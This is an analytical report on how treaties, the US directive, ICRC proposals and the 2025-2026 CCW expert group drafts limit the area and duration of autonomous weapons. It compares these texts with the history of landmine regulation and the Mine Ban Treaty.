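Apart from the mine rules, no treaty sets limits on area and time specifically for autonomous weapons. A US directive covers the subject but binds only the US military. The ICRC has proposed a fuller set of limits. An expert group of CCW states spent three years on a common text, and its draft of December 2025 would have confined these weapons to "a defined perimeter". The group had probably dropped that phrase by the time it agreed on its final report in September 2026.

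### The US directive: an area the commander chooses

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires the department to test its weapons and train their users so that the weapons complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

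The directive sets no maximum area or duration. It requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, whether the search area is a square two kilometres wide or a whole province. It leaves the size of those limits to the general law of attack and the commander's judgement.

The choice between stopping and contacting an operator also matters less when jamming blocks a weapon's satellite signal, because the same jamming may cut its radio link. The weapon can then comply only by stopping.

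The meaning of "engagement" is less clear. If an engagement starts only when the weapon has selected a target, the clause limits how the weapon finishes a strike but not how long it may search beforehand. On a broader reading, the clause would cover the whole six hours in the commander's square. Lawyers similarly disagree about when an attack begins.

The directive requires realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, which should mean jamming the weapon during trials. It also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. But it sets no maximum failure rate, so one programme could accept one escape in 100 missions while another accepts only one in 10,000.

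Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Some supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt as long as they target objects and not people.

The directive does not apply to mines, so it may not cover the US Navy's new Hammerhead, a moored mine that picks out submarines, even though it would cover a drone doing much the same job. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other government.

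### The ICRC's package

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules. It asked them to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.
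- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
- **Situations of use:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human supervision:** enough for a person to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Area is only one of several limits, and a weapon confined to a small zone must still meet the others. The weapon in the commander's square might meet the limits on area and duration, and an armoured troop carrier is military by nature. But the farmer's unwatched track would be a problem under the third limit, so the commander would have to close it or choose another place. The fourth limit would require an operator who can still reach the weapon in the fifth hour.

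The ICRC has kept to this position since. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", almost the same words the Mine Ban Treaty uses to define antipersonnel mines. The proposal would also ban any weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way, such as a drone that recognises human shapes from the air. Fencing the area or limiting how long the weapon operates would not exempt it from the ban.

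The ICRC worries that these weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that they would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, who might ignore any conditions armies had accepted.

It argues for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their status is much less likely to change between activation and attack. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be back on its normal route when the weapon detects it. The limit therefore makes it safer to rely on a judgement made at activation, and it would matter most in a zone that lasts for days. It doesn't remove the danger to people near the target.

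### The December 2025 draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, first in informal meetings and later in a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, the CCW's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or a set of recommendations.

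The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 from the CCW GGE on LAWS, as the expert group is known, contains the most detailed wording on zones. It was a provisional text, and its opening lines say that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. Paragraph 7 of its third section lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

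- **A.** Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- **B.** Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- **C.** Make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
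- **D.** Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.
- **E.** Limit operation to "a defined perimeter" and use to military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely.

B and E both concern area, and the draft does not explain how they differ. One reading is that B would require some limit on where the weapon operates, while E would require a definite line. Neither specifies a size. The commander's four corners would satisfy E, but so would a square 100 kilometres wide, which would enclose 2,500 times as much land. The draft also does not require anyone to tell people on the ground where the line is.

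The limit on engagements in B has no real counterpart in mine law, and it could be useful because it still works if the weapon leaves its zone. If a weapon with eight missiles picks a wrong target in 5% of its engagements, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in eight engagements is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If its user allows only two engagements before a person has to renew permission, the chance falls to about 10%, wherever the weapon is.

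C protects the zone's boundary because the zone's coordinates are among the mission parameters. Without C, a weapon that found no targets in its zone might extend its search into adjacent areas.

The wording "and/or" weakens D considerably because a state could comply with only a radio off-switch, which an enemy can jam, or only a timer, which cannot stop a bad attack before it expires. On this point, the December draft was closer to the 1980 mine protocol, which accepted remote control, than to the stricter 1996 one.

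Paragraph 7 uses "should" throughout, but an earlier paragraph prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. An army could break this prohibition even with a clearly drawn perimeter if it knew its geofence would fail under the jamming it expected.

### What changed by September 2026

At the March 2026 session, the number of states willing to start negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The chair circulated a new version on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. Delegates had one more week to agree, starting on 31 August. At the opening session, the chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations,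 *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

Delegates adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026) lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal talks on the last two evenings, so the transcripts do not record every change of wording. Together with the ICRC's paper, the transcripts still establish what happened to some of the December phrases and make it fairly clear what happened to others.

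| December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration and geographical scope | Probably kept, in words closer to the group's 2023 report |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Uncertain |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Kept in some form, as paragraph 36(d) |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | Probably still in the July draft; final wording uncertain |
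| Operation within "a defined perimeter" | Probably cut by July |
| Use only against military objects | Cut by July |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Cut on 3 September |

The evidence is firmest for the last two rows. In August, the ICRC complained that the July draft no longer limited the weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit it traced to measure E. The sentence in measure E that set this limit also included the perimeter. By July, the list had shrunk from five measures to four, so all of measure E seems to have been removed.

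The ICRC asked the group to restore the limit on targets but not the perimeter. It may have thought that a limit on geographical scope had the same effect, and the two may differ little for a weapon's user. But mine law also uses "perimeter" for an edge that people on the ground can see, so a later negotiator could have built a marking rule on that word more easily than on "geographical scope".

On 3 September, the chair presented the changes in a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript, he described one part of the measures on human control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The 2023 report said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. He was very likely referring to measure B. If so, the revised report kept the limits on area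 and time but may have replaced the number of engagements with the vaguer term "scale".

He also explained that the text now used "material" for changes to a weapon because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This reading is reasonable if it lets a drone steer round a hill. It becomes a problem if a commander can authorise in advance a rule that lets the weapon move its own boundary, because the weapon would then stay "within parameters" wherever it went.

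The chair removed the paragraph banning the manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully because delegates could not agree on its verb. Some refused "shall", which is treaty language, and the chair thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. The United Nations transcript of the session shows that Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and that the Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile later raised the same point.

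Some of the stronger language remained in the July draft. Paragraph 32 still prohibited weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and on the final day Türkiye named it among the paragraphs it was ready to accept.

### Which weapons the report covers

A limit on area applies only to weapons that the text covers, and delegates argued over the definition until the last day. The chair recorded his understanding that paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, classifies a system by what it is capable of doing, regardless of its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

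He added that a weapon may fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and send the weapon against that group. He considered the weapon covered if they give it only a category of target and the weapon itself selects which objects to attack.

A sensor-fused munition fired at a column of tanks that the gunner has located would probably not be covered, but the weapon in the commander's square would be, because the commander has given it only a type of vehicle. This distinction is sensible because the commander depends far more on the square's boundary than the gunner does. A commander could try to avoid being covered by calling every carrier in the square "the enemy battalion", and the chair's explanation would then be the best available answer.

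It is uncertain how much weight that explanation carries. Türkiye called paragraph 25 descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. The title of a 2026 legal commentary on EJIL:Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also raises the question of whether the group had reached "Consensus Without Agreement".

### Compared with the 1996 mine rules

The table compares the texts with what Amended Protocol II requires for antipersonnel mines. It includes the December draft because that draft's full wording on perimeters is the most ambitious the group produced, although the group never agreed to it.

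| | Amended Protocol II | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposals | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A perimeter around mines without timers | Whatever the commander intends | Limited, with no figure | "Defined perimeter", with no figure |
| Time | No limit inside a guarded perimeter | Whatever the commander intends | Limited, with no figure | Limited, with no figure |
| Marking | Signs that people can see before they enter | None | None | None |
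| Monitoring | Military personnel watch the area | No duty to watch the area | Human supervision of the weapon | No duty to watch the area |
| Excluding civilians | Fence or other means, which must work | None | Use only where civilians are absent, as one option | None |
| Clearance | Before leaving, unless another state's forces take over | None | None | None |
| Reliability | For timed mines, at most 10% left after 30 days and 1 in 1,000 working after 120 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

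The newer texts mostly regulate the weapon and its user, while the 1996 rules for mines without timers regulate the ground where the mines are laid. A boundary can limit where a weapon attacks, limit how long the danger lasts, and keep civilians out. The newer texts address the first two but largely omit the third. The ICRC comes closest to addressing it, but choosing a place without civilians does not ensure that none arrive later.

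Part of this gap is reasonable, since the 1996 rules do not require fences around scattered mines either. But for scattered antipersonnel mines, they set reliability figures instead. Negotiators working on autonomous weapons have so far left out the fencing requirement without adding reliability figures.

A numerical reliability limit for autonomous weapons would be hard to write. A mine does one thing, and an engineer can count how many are still live after 120 days. For an autonomous weapon, states would have to specify the jamming, the weather and the kind of failure that the figure covers, and they would probably argue over all three. A number is still possible, since British civil drone operators already work with a limit of one escape in 1,000 flight hours. The July draft gave no number. It required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable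 and reliable", as the ICRC summarised it, and two armies could interpret "adequately" very differently.

Clearance is less of a gap than the table suggests. Another CCW protocol, agreed in 2003, already deals with explosive remnants of war and would probably cover the unexploded warhead of a crashed drone. It requires the party in control of the ground to mark and clear such remnants after the fighting. But this duty begins only once the weapon has become debris, so it does not protect someone who walks into the zone while the weapon is still searching for targets.

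### What governments wanted from the November conference

In the September report, the group asked the CCW's Review Conference, due in November, to endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions governments set out at a preparatory meeting the week after the report.

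Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considered human control important and wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. Under that approach, Russia could choose to confine a weapon to a zone, but no common rule would require it to. Russia also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

On 3 September, the United States told the group that the September draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and gave a robust basis for further work, though it opposed a new binding instrument and held that existing law was enough. Its main concern was legal accuracy. It wanted the text to separate existing law from new ideas, because states belong to different treaties. This distinction would have mattered for limits on area and time, which no existing rule of attack spells out for autonomous weapons.

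European governments did not all want the same thing:

- Austria said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and asked for negotiations on a protocol. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.
- Switzerland called the revised September text the minimum it could accept as a basis for moving forward.
- France could live with it and stressed that it was not a treaty.
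- Norway described the possible agreement as a "razor-thin landing zone" and expected to improve the text later.
- The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could command broad support, and did not call for a treaty in its statement.

Peru's ambassador was to chair the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons. In the September talks, Peru had supported the prohibitions, the legal reviews and the requirements for reliable and predictable weapons. Türkiye accepted the report but said that it should not become a step towards any binding instrument.

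The ICRC wanted treaty negotiations in 2027 and considered the July draft a sufficient basis for them, despite the missing limits. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly thought the final report was enough to begin negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress made. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument by the middle of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

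The CCW works by consensus, so that majority was not enough. The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran through the night. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says the attempt to agree on treaty negotiations failed just before five in the morning and attributes the failure to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from large arms producers, naming both the United States and Russia. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

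The parties agreed to work for two more years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal force remains undecided. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year. The new mandate may lead to a binding treaty or to a list of recommendations. In either case, all 128 parties must accept the result, so a single government can block any required perimeter, time limit or reliability figure.

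## Does the history of mine law favour regulating zones or banning the weapon?

Governments faced a similar choice over antipersonnel mines in the 1990s and tried both options. In May 1996, CCW members agreed by consensus that armies could keep using these mines if they were inside guarded perimeters or had timers. Sixteen months later, many of the same states adopted a ban with no exception for either. Both treaties are still in force, so we can compare their results, but only imperfectly, because the states that joined the ban were often those that needed mines least.

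### How states divided between 1995 and 1997

At the CCW's first review conference, which opened in Vienna in September 1995, delegates agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) cites this decision as evidence that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it. The delegates could not agree on mines in Vienna and needed two more sessions in Geneva to reach an agreement.

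The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all wanted to keep antipersonnel mines. They argued that mines slow an attacker and help a smaller army hold its ground, and the United States cited South Korea, which faced a larger army across the border. On this view, mines harmed civilians mainly because they were unmarked and stayed live for decades, so the remedy was better fences, records and timers. In May 1996, President Clinton announced that US forces would give up mines without timers everywhere except Korea but keep timed ones until there was an international ban. Supporters of regulation also doubted that a treaty could achieve much without the main producers and users.

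These governments disagreed about how strict the rules should be. The United States already had timed mines, while Russia and China worried about the cost of converting or replacing theirs. They reached consensus partly by allowing a nine-year delay for existing mines.

The campaign for a ban had begun in October 1992, when six organisations, including some that cleared mines or treated survivors, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The ICRC also came out for a ban. Their main objections to the 1996 rules were:

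- **Complexity.** Few armed groups in a civil war would follow a technical annex with separate failure rates for day 30 and day 120. A study of 26 conflicts that the ICRC commissioned in 1996 concluded that even professional armies had rarely managed to mark and map their minefields properly in combat.
- **Delay.** Civilians would go on stepping on non-compliant mines for years while armies replaced them.
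- **Enforcement.** The protocol had no inspectors, and proving a breach could require knowing where a fence had stood and who had controlled the ground. Under a ban, using the mine at all would be a breach.
- **Timed mines.** They were as dangerous as any others while active, and armies could scatter them over wide areas. Exempting them would also have let rich armies keep their mines while poorer ones gave up theirs.

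The ICRC's study also argued that mines had seldom affected the outcome of a war. That claim is weaker than the one about marking, because nobody can know how a war would have ended without mines, and the ICRC, which paid for the study, was campaigning for a ban.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. The negotiations took place outside the CCW, so no single state could block them. At the final session in Oslo, the United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and an exemption for timed antipersonnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

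### Lewis's argument for copying the 1996 rules

In a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal Forum, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, John Lewis proposed Amended Protocol II as a model for autonomous weapons. His argument has three premises:

1. The law of war should aim to reduce suffering. Lewis sets aside the objection that it is wrong for a machine to kill, whatever the consequences.
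2. Some uses of autonomous weapons would pose very little risk to civilians, such as a robotic submarine operating in an isolated part of the sea.
3. Powerful states are more likely to follow moderate rules than to give up a useful weapon.

He concludes that regulation would probably prevent more suffering than a ban. He chose the mine protocol because mines and autonomous weapons both attack without further human input, threaten people within set limits, and have technical features that a treaty can specify. The protocol focuses on the commander's decision to lay the mines, and Lewis would similarly focus on the decision to deploy the weapon. His rules would cover at least five subjects:

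- **The weapon:** the quality of its sensors, its ability to assess what people are doing, and perhaps whether it learns from encounters.
- **The surroundings:** how many civilians are there. Until the technology improves, this might mean outlawing use in densely populated areas. Commanders should also avoid places such as schools.
- **The enemy:** whether its fighters wear uniforms or blend in with civilians, and how they try to evade detection.
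- **Human control:** whether an operator can override the weapon or shut it down. The rules might require this for some weapons.
- **Other risks:** for example, the weather, the strength of the warhead, whether the weapon moves, and the chance that it will leave its zone.

Commanders who knowingly used a weapon in a way likely to harm civilians would face punishment.

Lewis wants specific rules because commanders can struggle to apply abstract principles in battle. But most of his list consists of things to consider, with no thresholds, whereas the mine protocol specifies failure rates, distances and the size of signs. His list also leaves out the protocol's duties to mark the ground, keep civilians out and clear up afterwards. He presents the list as a starting point, so negotiators could add those duties.

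The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because states may comply with moderate rules only because those rules require little change. Suppose that the states willing to join a ban cause 30% of the harm from a weapon, and that the ban ends all of it. A weaker treaty attracts states that cause 60% of the harm, and reduces their share by a fraction *x*. The weaker treaty does better only if:

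0.60 × *x* > 0.30, so *x* > 0.5

The weaker treaty would have to halve the harm that its members cause. But if the states willing to join the ban cause only 6% of the harm, the weaker treaty would have to reduce the harm its members cause by just over 10%. Lewis's case therefore depends on who would join each treaty and how much the rules would change their behaviour. The calculation leaves out any effect on states that don't join.

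### Moyes's argument against accepting small zones

Richard Moyes's argument, in his essay for Article 36, is that accepting small zones would lead to larger ones. He calls a zone limited in space and time a "partition". The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An army can use a very simple weapon, even one that attacks every human shape, if a commander is prepared to say that all such attacks inside the partition would be lawful.
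2. In a small enough partition, such as a building that holds only enemy fighters, the commander may be right.
3. Once governments accept that case, they have no clear reason to stop at any particular larger size.
4. Armies will therefore set the limits case by case, and outsiders will have little means of holding them to account.

He concludes that states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons.

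One possible limit is to forbid zones for autonomous weapons where civilians are at risk. Moyes argues that states have already rejected this limit elsewhere. The CCW's mine rules and the rule of proportionality both allow some danger to civilians. As far as he knew, no state had said that armies must not use sensor-fused munitions in places where a civilian object could set one off. Without such a limit, the only safeguard left is an army's assurance that it has weighed the risks carefully. According to Moyes, governments defended cluster munitions with such assurances for years but did nothing to investigate the harm on the ground.

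The best reply is that a treaty can set a numerical limit even if no principle determines the exact number. Amended Protocol II lets soldiers use directional charges on tripwires without a fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours. Nobody could show that 72 hours is right and 80 is wrong, but a commander can't extend the limit to a month, and the figure has not changed in 30 years. However, this reply only works if negotiators agree on numbers, and the recent drafts on autonomous weapons contain none for area or time. Moyes's argument is therefore stronger against those drafts than against regulation in general.

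A ban also has to define which weapons it covers. Human Rights Watch, a leading supporter of a ban, points out that the Mine Ban Treaty allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, because a person then decides whom to attack and when. It is fairly easy to tell whether a soldier or the victim sets off a mine. For autonomous weapons, the organisation wants to ban systems that operate without "meaningful human control", which is harder to define, and systems that use sensor data such as weight or heat to select people as targets. It would regulate the rest, including some of the weapons that Lewis wants to regulate.

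### What happened after the ban

The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. Few armies would have destroyed usable mines on this scale without a treaty deadline, although they do replace old weapons anyway. The campaign's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate, While Five Countries Take Dangerous Step Away* (2025) reports that 31 members had finished clearing their land of mines since 1999.

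Production also fell. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, but by 2025 the campaign listed 12 that still made them or had not ruled it out, and only four of those appeared to be active. It is harder to say how much of this the ban caused, partly because exports were already declining before 1997. The United States had stopped its own in 1992.

Casualties are a poor measure of the ban's effect. The Monitor's yearly count fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to between 3,000 and 4,000 in 2013, then rose above 8,000 in 2016. Much of the fall came as wars ended in places such as Angola and Sri Lanka and clearance teams removed old mines. Wars in countries such as Syria and Yemen, along with improvised mines, accounted for much of the later rise. The count also includes casualties from shells and bombs that the treaty does not cover, and there is no comparable count from before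 the ban.

Most new use by governments now comes from outside the treaty. In its coverage of the 2026 *Landmine Monitor*, ABC News names five governments that used antipersonnel mines:

| Government | In the Mine Ban Treaty? | In Amended Protocol II? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes, but says it has suspended it | Yes |
| Myanmar | No | No |
| Iran | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No |

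Three of the five belong to neither treaty. Milder rules may attract more states than a ban does, but they have not attracted some of the most persistent users of mines. Myanmar's army, for example, has laid mines every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999.

Armed groups used mines in 12 countries, 10 of which have joined the mine ban treaty. A government that joins can destroy its own mines, but it cannot make a rebel group give up homemade ones.

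Supporters of the ban say that it also created a stigma that restrains states outside it, and their best example is the United States. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, reports that US forces used antipersonnel mines only once between 1991 and 2014, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But stigma can't be the whole explanation, because US forces apparently also stopped using anti-tank mines on any large scale, even though the treaty allows them. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, describes the reported scattering of anti-tank mines near Shiraz, Iran, in March 2026 as the first major American use since the Gulf War. US forces spent most of the years in between attacking or fighting insurgents, when they had less need for minefields of either kind.

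### Did armies keep to the 1996 rules?

Lewis's evidence that states follow Amended Protocol II is weak. He cites a 2013 book by Alan Bryden, which finds "high levels of compliance by members" with the letter of their treaty obligations. But that finding covers both the protocol and the mine ban, so it does not favour either. Lewis acknowledges that some states have broken the protocol and argues only that partial compliance is better than a ban that influential states refuse to join.

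He also had little else to cite, because the protocol produces little information about minefields. Its members submit annual reports on subjects such as training, clearance and changes to their laws, but they don't have to list their minefields or show that the fences are standing. China, which has joined the protocol but not the ban, told a 2018 meeting that in 1996 it had stopped importing mines that fall short of the protocol's standards, according to a United Nations document (2025). That doesn't show whether Chinese soldiers mark and guard the mines they lay.

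One of the larger tests came in 2001 and 2002, when India and Pakistan laid mines along their border during a military crisis. Both countries belong to Amended Protocol II, and both said they were following it. But the Monitor received many reports of civilian casualties and questioned whether the fences and signs were adequate. Both armies were well organised, controlled the land and did not end up fighting a full war, so they had better conditions than most.

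The protocol has faced a harder test in Ukraine, where Russia, a party to it, has laid antipersonnel mines on a huge scale since 2022. Many of these minefields had no fence, but the protocol excuses a force from fencing when direct enemy action makes it impossible. An outsider who finds an unmarked Russian minefield near the front may therefore be unable to prove a breach, as supporters of the ban had predicted.

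Members have broken the ban too. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still have mines. Thailand also accuses Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. But the Greek and Ukrainian breaches are easy to establish, because the treaty set a deadline and both countries missed it.

The ban therefore has the better record on what outsiders can check. Little is known about how well armies have followed the protocol's rules on fences and signs, which is a weakness in rules meant to protect civilians.

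### Five members leave

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal together in June 2025, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

With the recent arrival of Lebanon, the treaty had 162 members in November 2026.

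All five said they were responding to the threat from Russia. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". But in January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces had opposed leaving, saying that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many people in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as critical.

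The governments may have had good military reasons to change their minds. By late 2024, Russian troops in Ukraine were often advancing on foot, and antipersonnel mines are more useful against foot soldiers than against the armoured columns the Latvian general had in mind. The governments may also have wanted to signal resolve to Moscow. Finland completed a review of the question in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

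The treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A state can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war at that point, it remains a member until the war ends. This stops a member from abandoning the ban once fighting starts, but it also gives a member that fears an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace.

Ukraine did not leave the treaty in time, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, because Russia had promised in 1994 not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and exists partly to govern conduct in war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected the suspension in December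 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, and called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty. The dispute was still open in December 2026, according to Global Rift.

The same meeting expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. If a state that leaves faces little more than a statement of regret, other members that feel threatened may leave too.

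### What the leaving states promise

All five countries still belong to Amended Protocol II, so leaving the ban returns them to its 1996 rule, under which they can either guard the perimeter of a minefield or use mines that disable themselves after a set time.

Finland has given the most detail. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*, Stubb promises to keep all of Finland's mines in storage during peacetime. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026) reports that the army will train soldiers, conscripts and reservists to mark, document and monitor minefields and to choose places where the mines will not harm civilians.

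The Finnish army has not promised timers for its first new mines, however. It wants them to be simple, cheap and quick to produce, and will consider remote control and automatic neutralisation later. It expects the first mines in 2027 and will use directional charges it already owns until then. Mines without timers would have to stay inside a fenced and guarded perimeter until the army cleared them. But Finland wants the mines in case Russia invades, and its soldiers would be most likely to lose control of the perimeter during an invasion. Live mines could then be left unguarded behind Russian lines.

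In their joint statement, the Polish and Baltic ministers promised to respect the law of war and protect civilians, but they gave no plan for fences, maps or timers. Lithuania and Poland also intend to produce mines. The protocol still binds these states, even without a specific promise.

The ban will still have some effect on countries that have left it. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines over the next few years. It can leave the treaty in six months, but rebuilding its stockpile will take several years because it has to develop, buy and store new mines.

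### American policy without geographic limits

Since the 1990s, the United States has repeatedly changed the area in which its forces may use antipersonnel mines:

- In 2014, the Obama administration limited their use to the Korean Peninsula.
- In 2020, the first Trump administration allowed timed mines anywhere.
- In 2022, the Biden administration restored the Korean limit, but in late 2024 it sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.
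- On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked the Biden policy.

The interim policy from the US Department of War (2025), as the defence department is now called, has no express geographic limits. Regional commanders may authorise timed mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances", and must inform the secretary, Pete Hegseth, as soon as practicable afterwards. Officials had 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, and the interim one stays in force until Hegseth signs a replacement.

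These changes partly support Moyes. A later policy dropped the small, clearly defined exception for Korea and set no new geographic limit. But the limits also tightened twice, so the permitted zones did not grow steadily. Each time, a new administration chose a different policy. The protocol's figures have been more stable because no government can change them alone.

The time limit has also been more stable than the geographic one. Under the interim policy, every mine US forces use must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. This includes hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines, for which Amended Protocol II sets no such deadline. The Department of Defense had already adopted the 30-day limit in 2020. US forces must also record their minefields, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and deal with the mines promptly after the fighting.

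The US record is some of the best evidence for Lewis's view. The United States has refused to join the ban for almost 30 years, but it has accepted timers and in some respects goes further than the protocol requires. But accepting timers was easier for a country that already made timed mines, and US policy does not include a general duty to fence minefields. The reported use of anti-tank mines near Shiraz also shows a limit of timers. According to FCNL, weapons experts said the mines fell over a village. If so, residents would have been in danger until the timers ran out, even if every timer worked.

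### Which lessons depend on the mine?

Some of this history reflects the fact that mines are cheap, stay in one place and last for years.

Mines are cheap, so armies have laid them in huge numbers and rebels have made their own. A ban on an expensive weapon that only a few states could build would need to restrain fewer users. But autonomous weapons may not stay expensive. Small drones already cost little, and once someone has written targeting software, others can copy it at almost no cost.

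An army can in principle fence and map mines because they stay in place. The doubts about Indian and Pakistani fences therefore apply mainly to other stationary weapons, such as sentry guns.

Mines last for years and went on injuring people long after the wars in which armies laid them, which gave the campaign for a ban much of its force. Lewis argues that autonomous weapons would almost eliminate this problem because their users could probably track them and switch them off remotely. He is largely right about drones, which run out of power within hours, but not about a sentry gun with a permanent power supply or a sea mine that stays armed for months.

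The value of destroying stockpiles also depends on how hard the weapons are to replace. Finland needs factories and several years to replace its mines. But some autonomous weapons may differ from remotely controlled ones only in their software. The makers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun added a mode in which a person must approve each shot. If a country withdrew from a ban on autonomous weapons, its army might be able to turn such a mode off in minutes. A ban that left the hardware in place would therefore be much easier to reverse than the Mine Ban Treaty has been.

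Other lessons come from how armies and governments behave, and would apply to almost any weapon confined to a zone:

- **Armies lose ground.** The force that set up the zone may have to abandon it, along with its roadblocks and warning signs.
- **They have weak incentives to report failures.** Admitting that a weapon left its zone could help the enemy and expose commanders to punishment.
- **Those who set a limit can often change it.** US policy has done this with mines, and Israel has done it with the yellow line in Gaza.
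- **Governments reconsider when they feel threatened.** The five European states accepted the ban when they felt safer and left when the risk of war increased.

The last of these is a problem for regulation as well as for a ban. A government that fears invasion may leave a treaty that limits its zones, or it may stay and interpret the limits loosely. If the treaty had the same notice period as the mine ban, the government's neighbours would have six months' warning of a withdrawal, but they might never find out about a loose interpretation.
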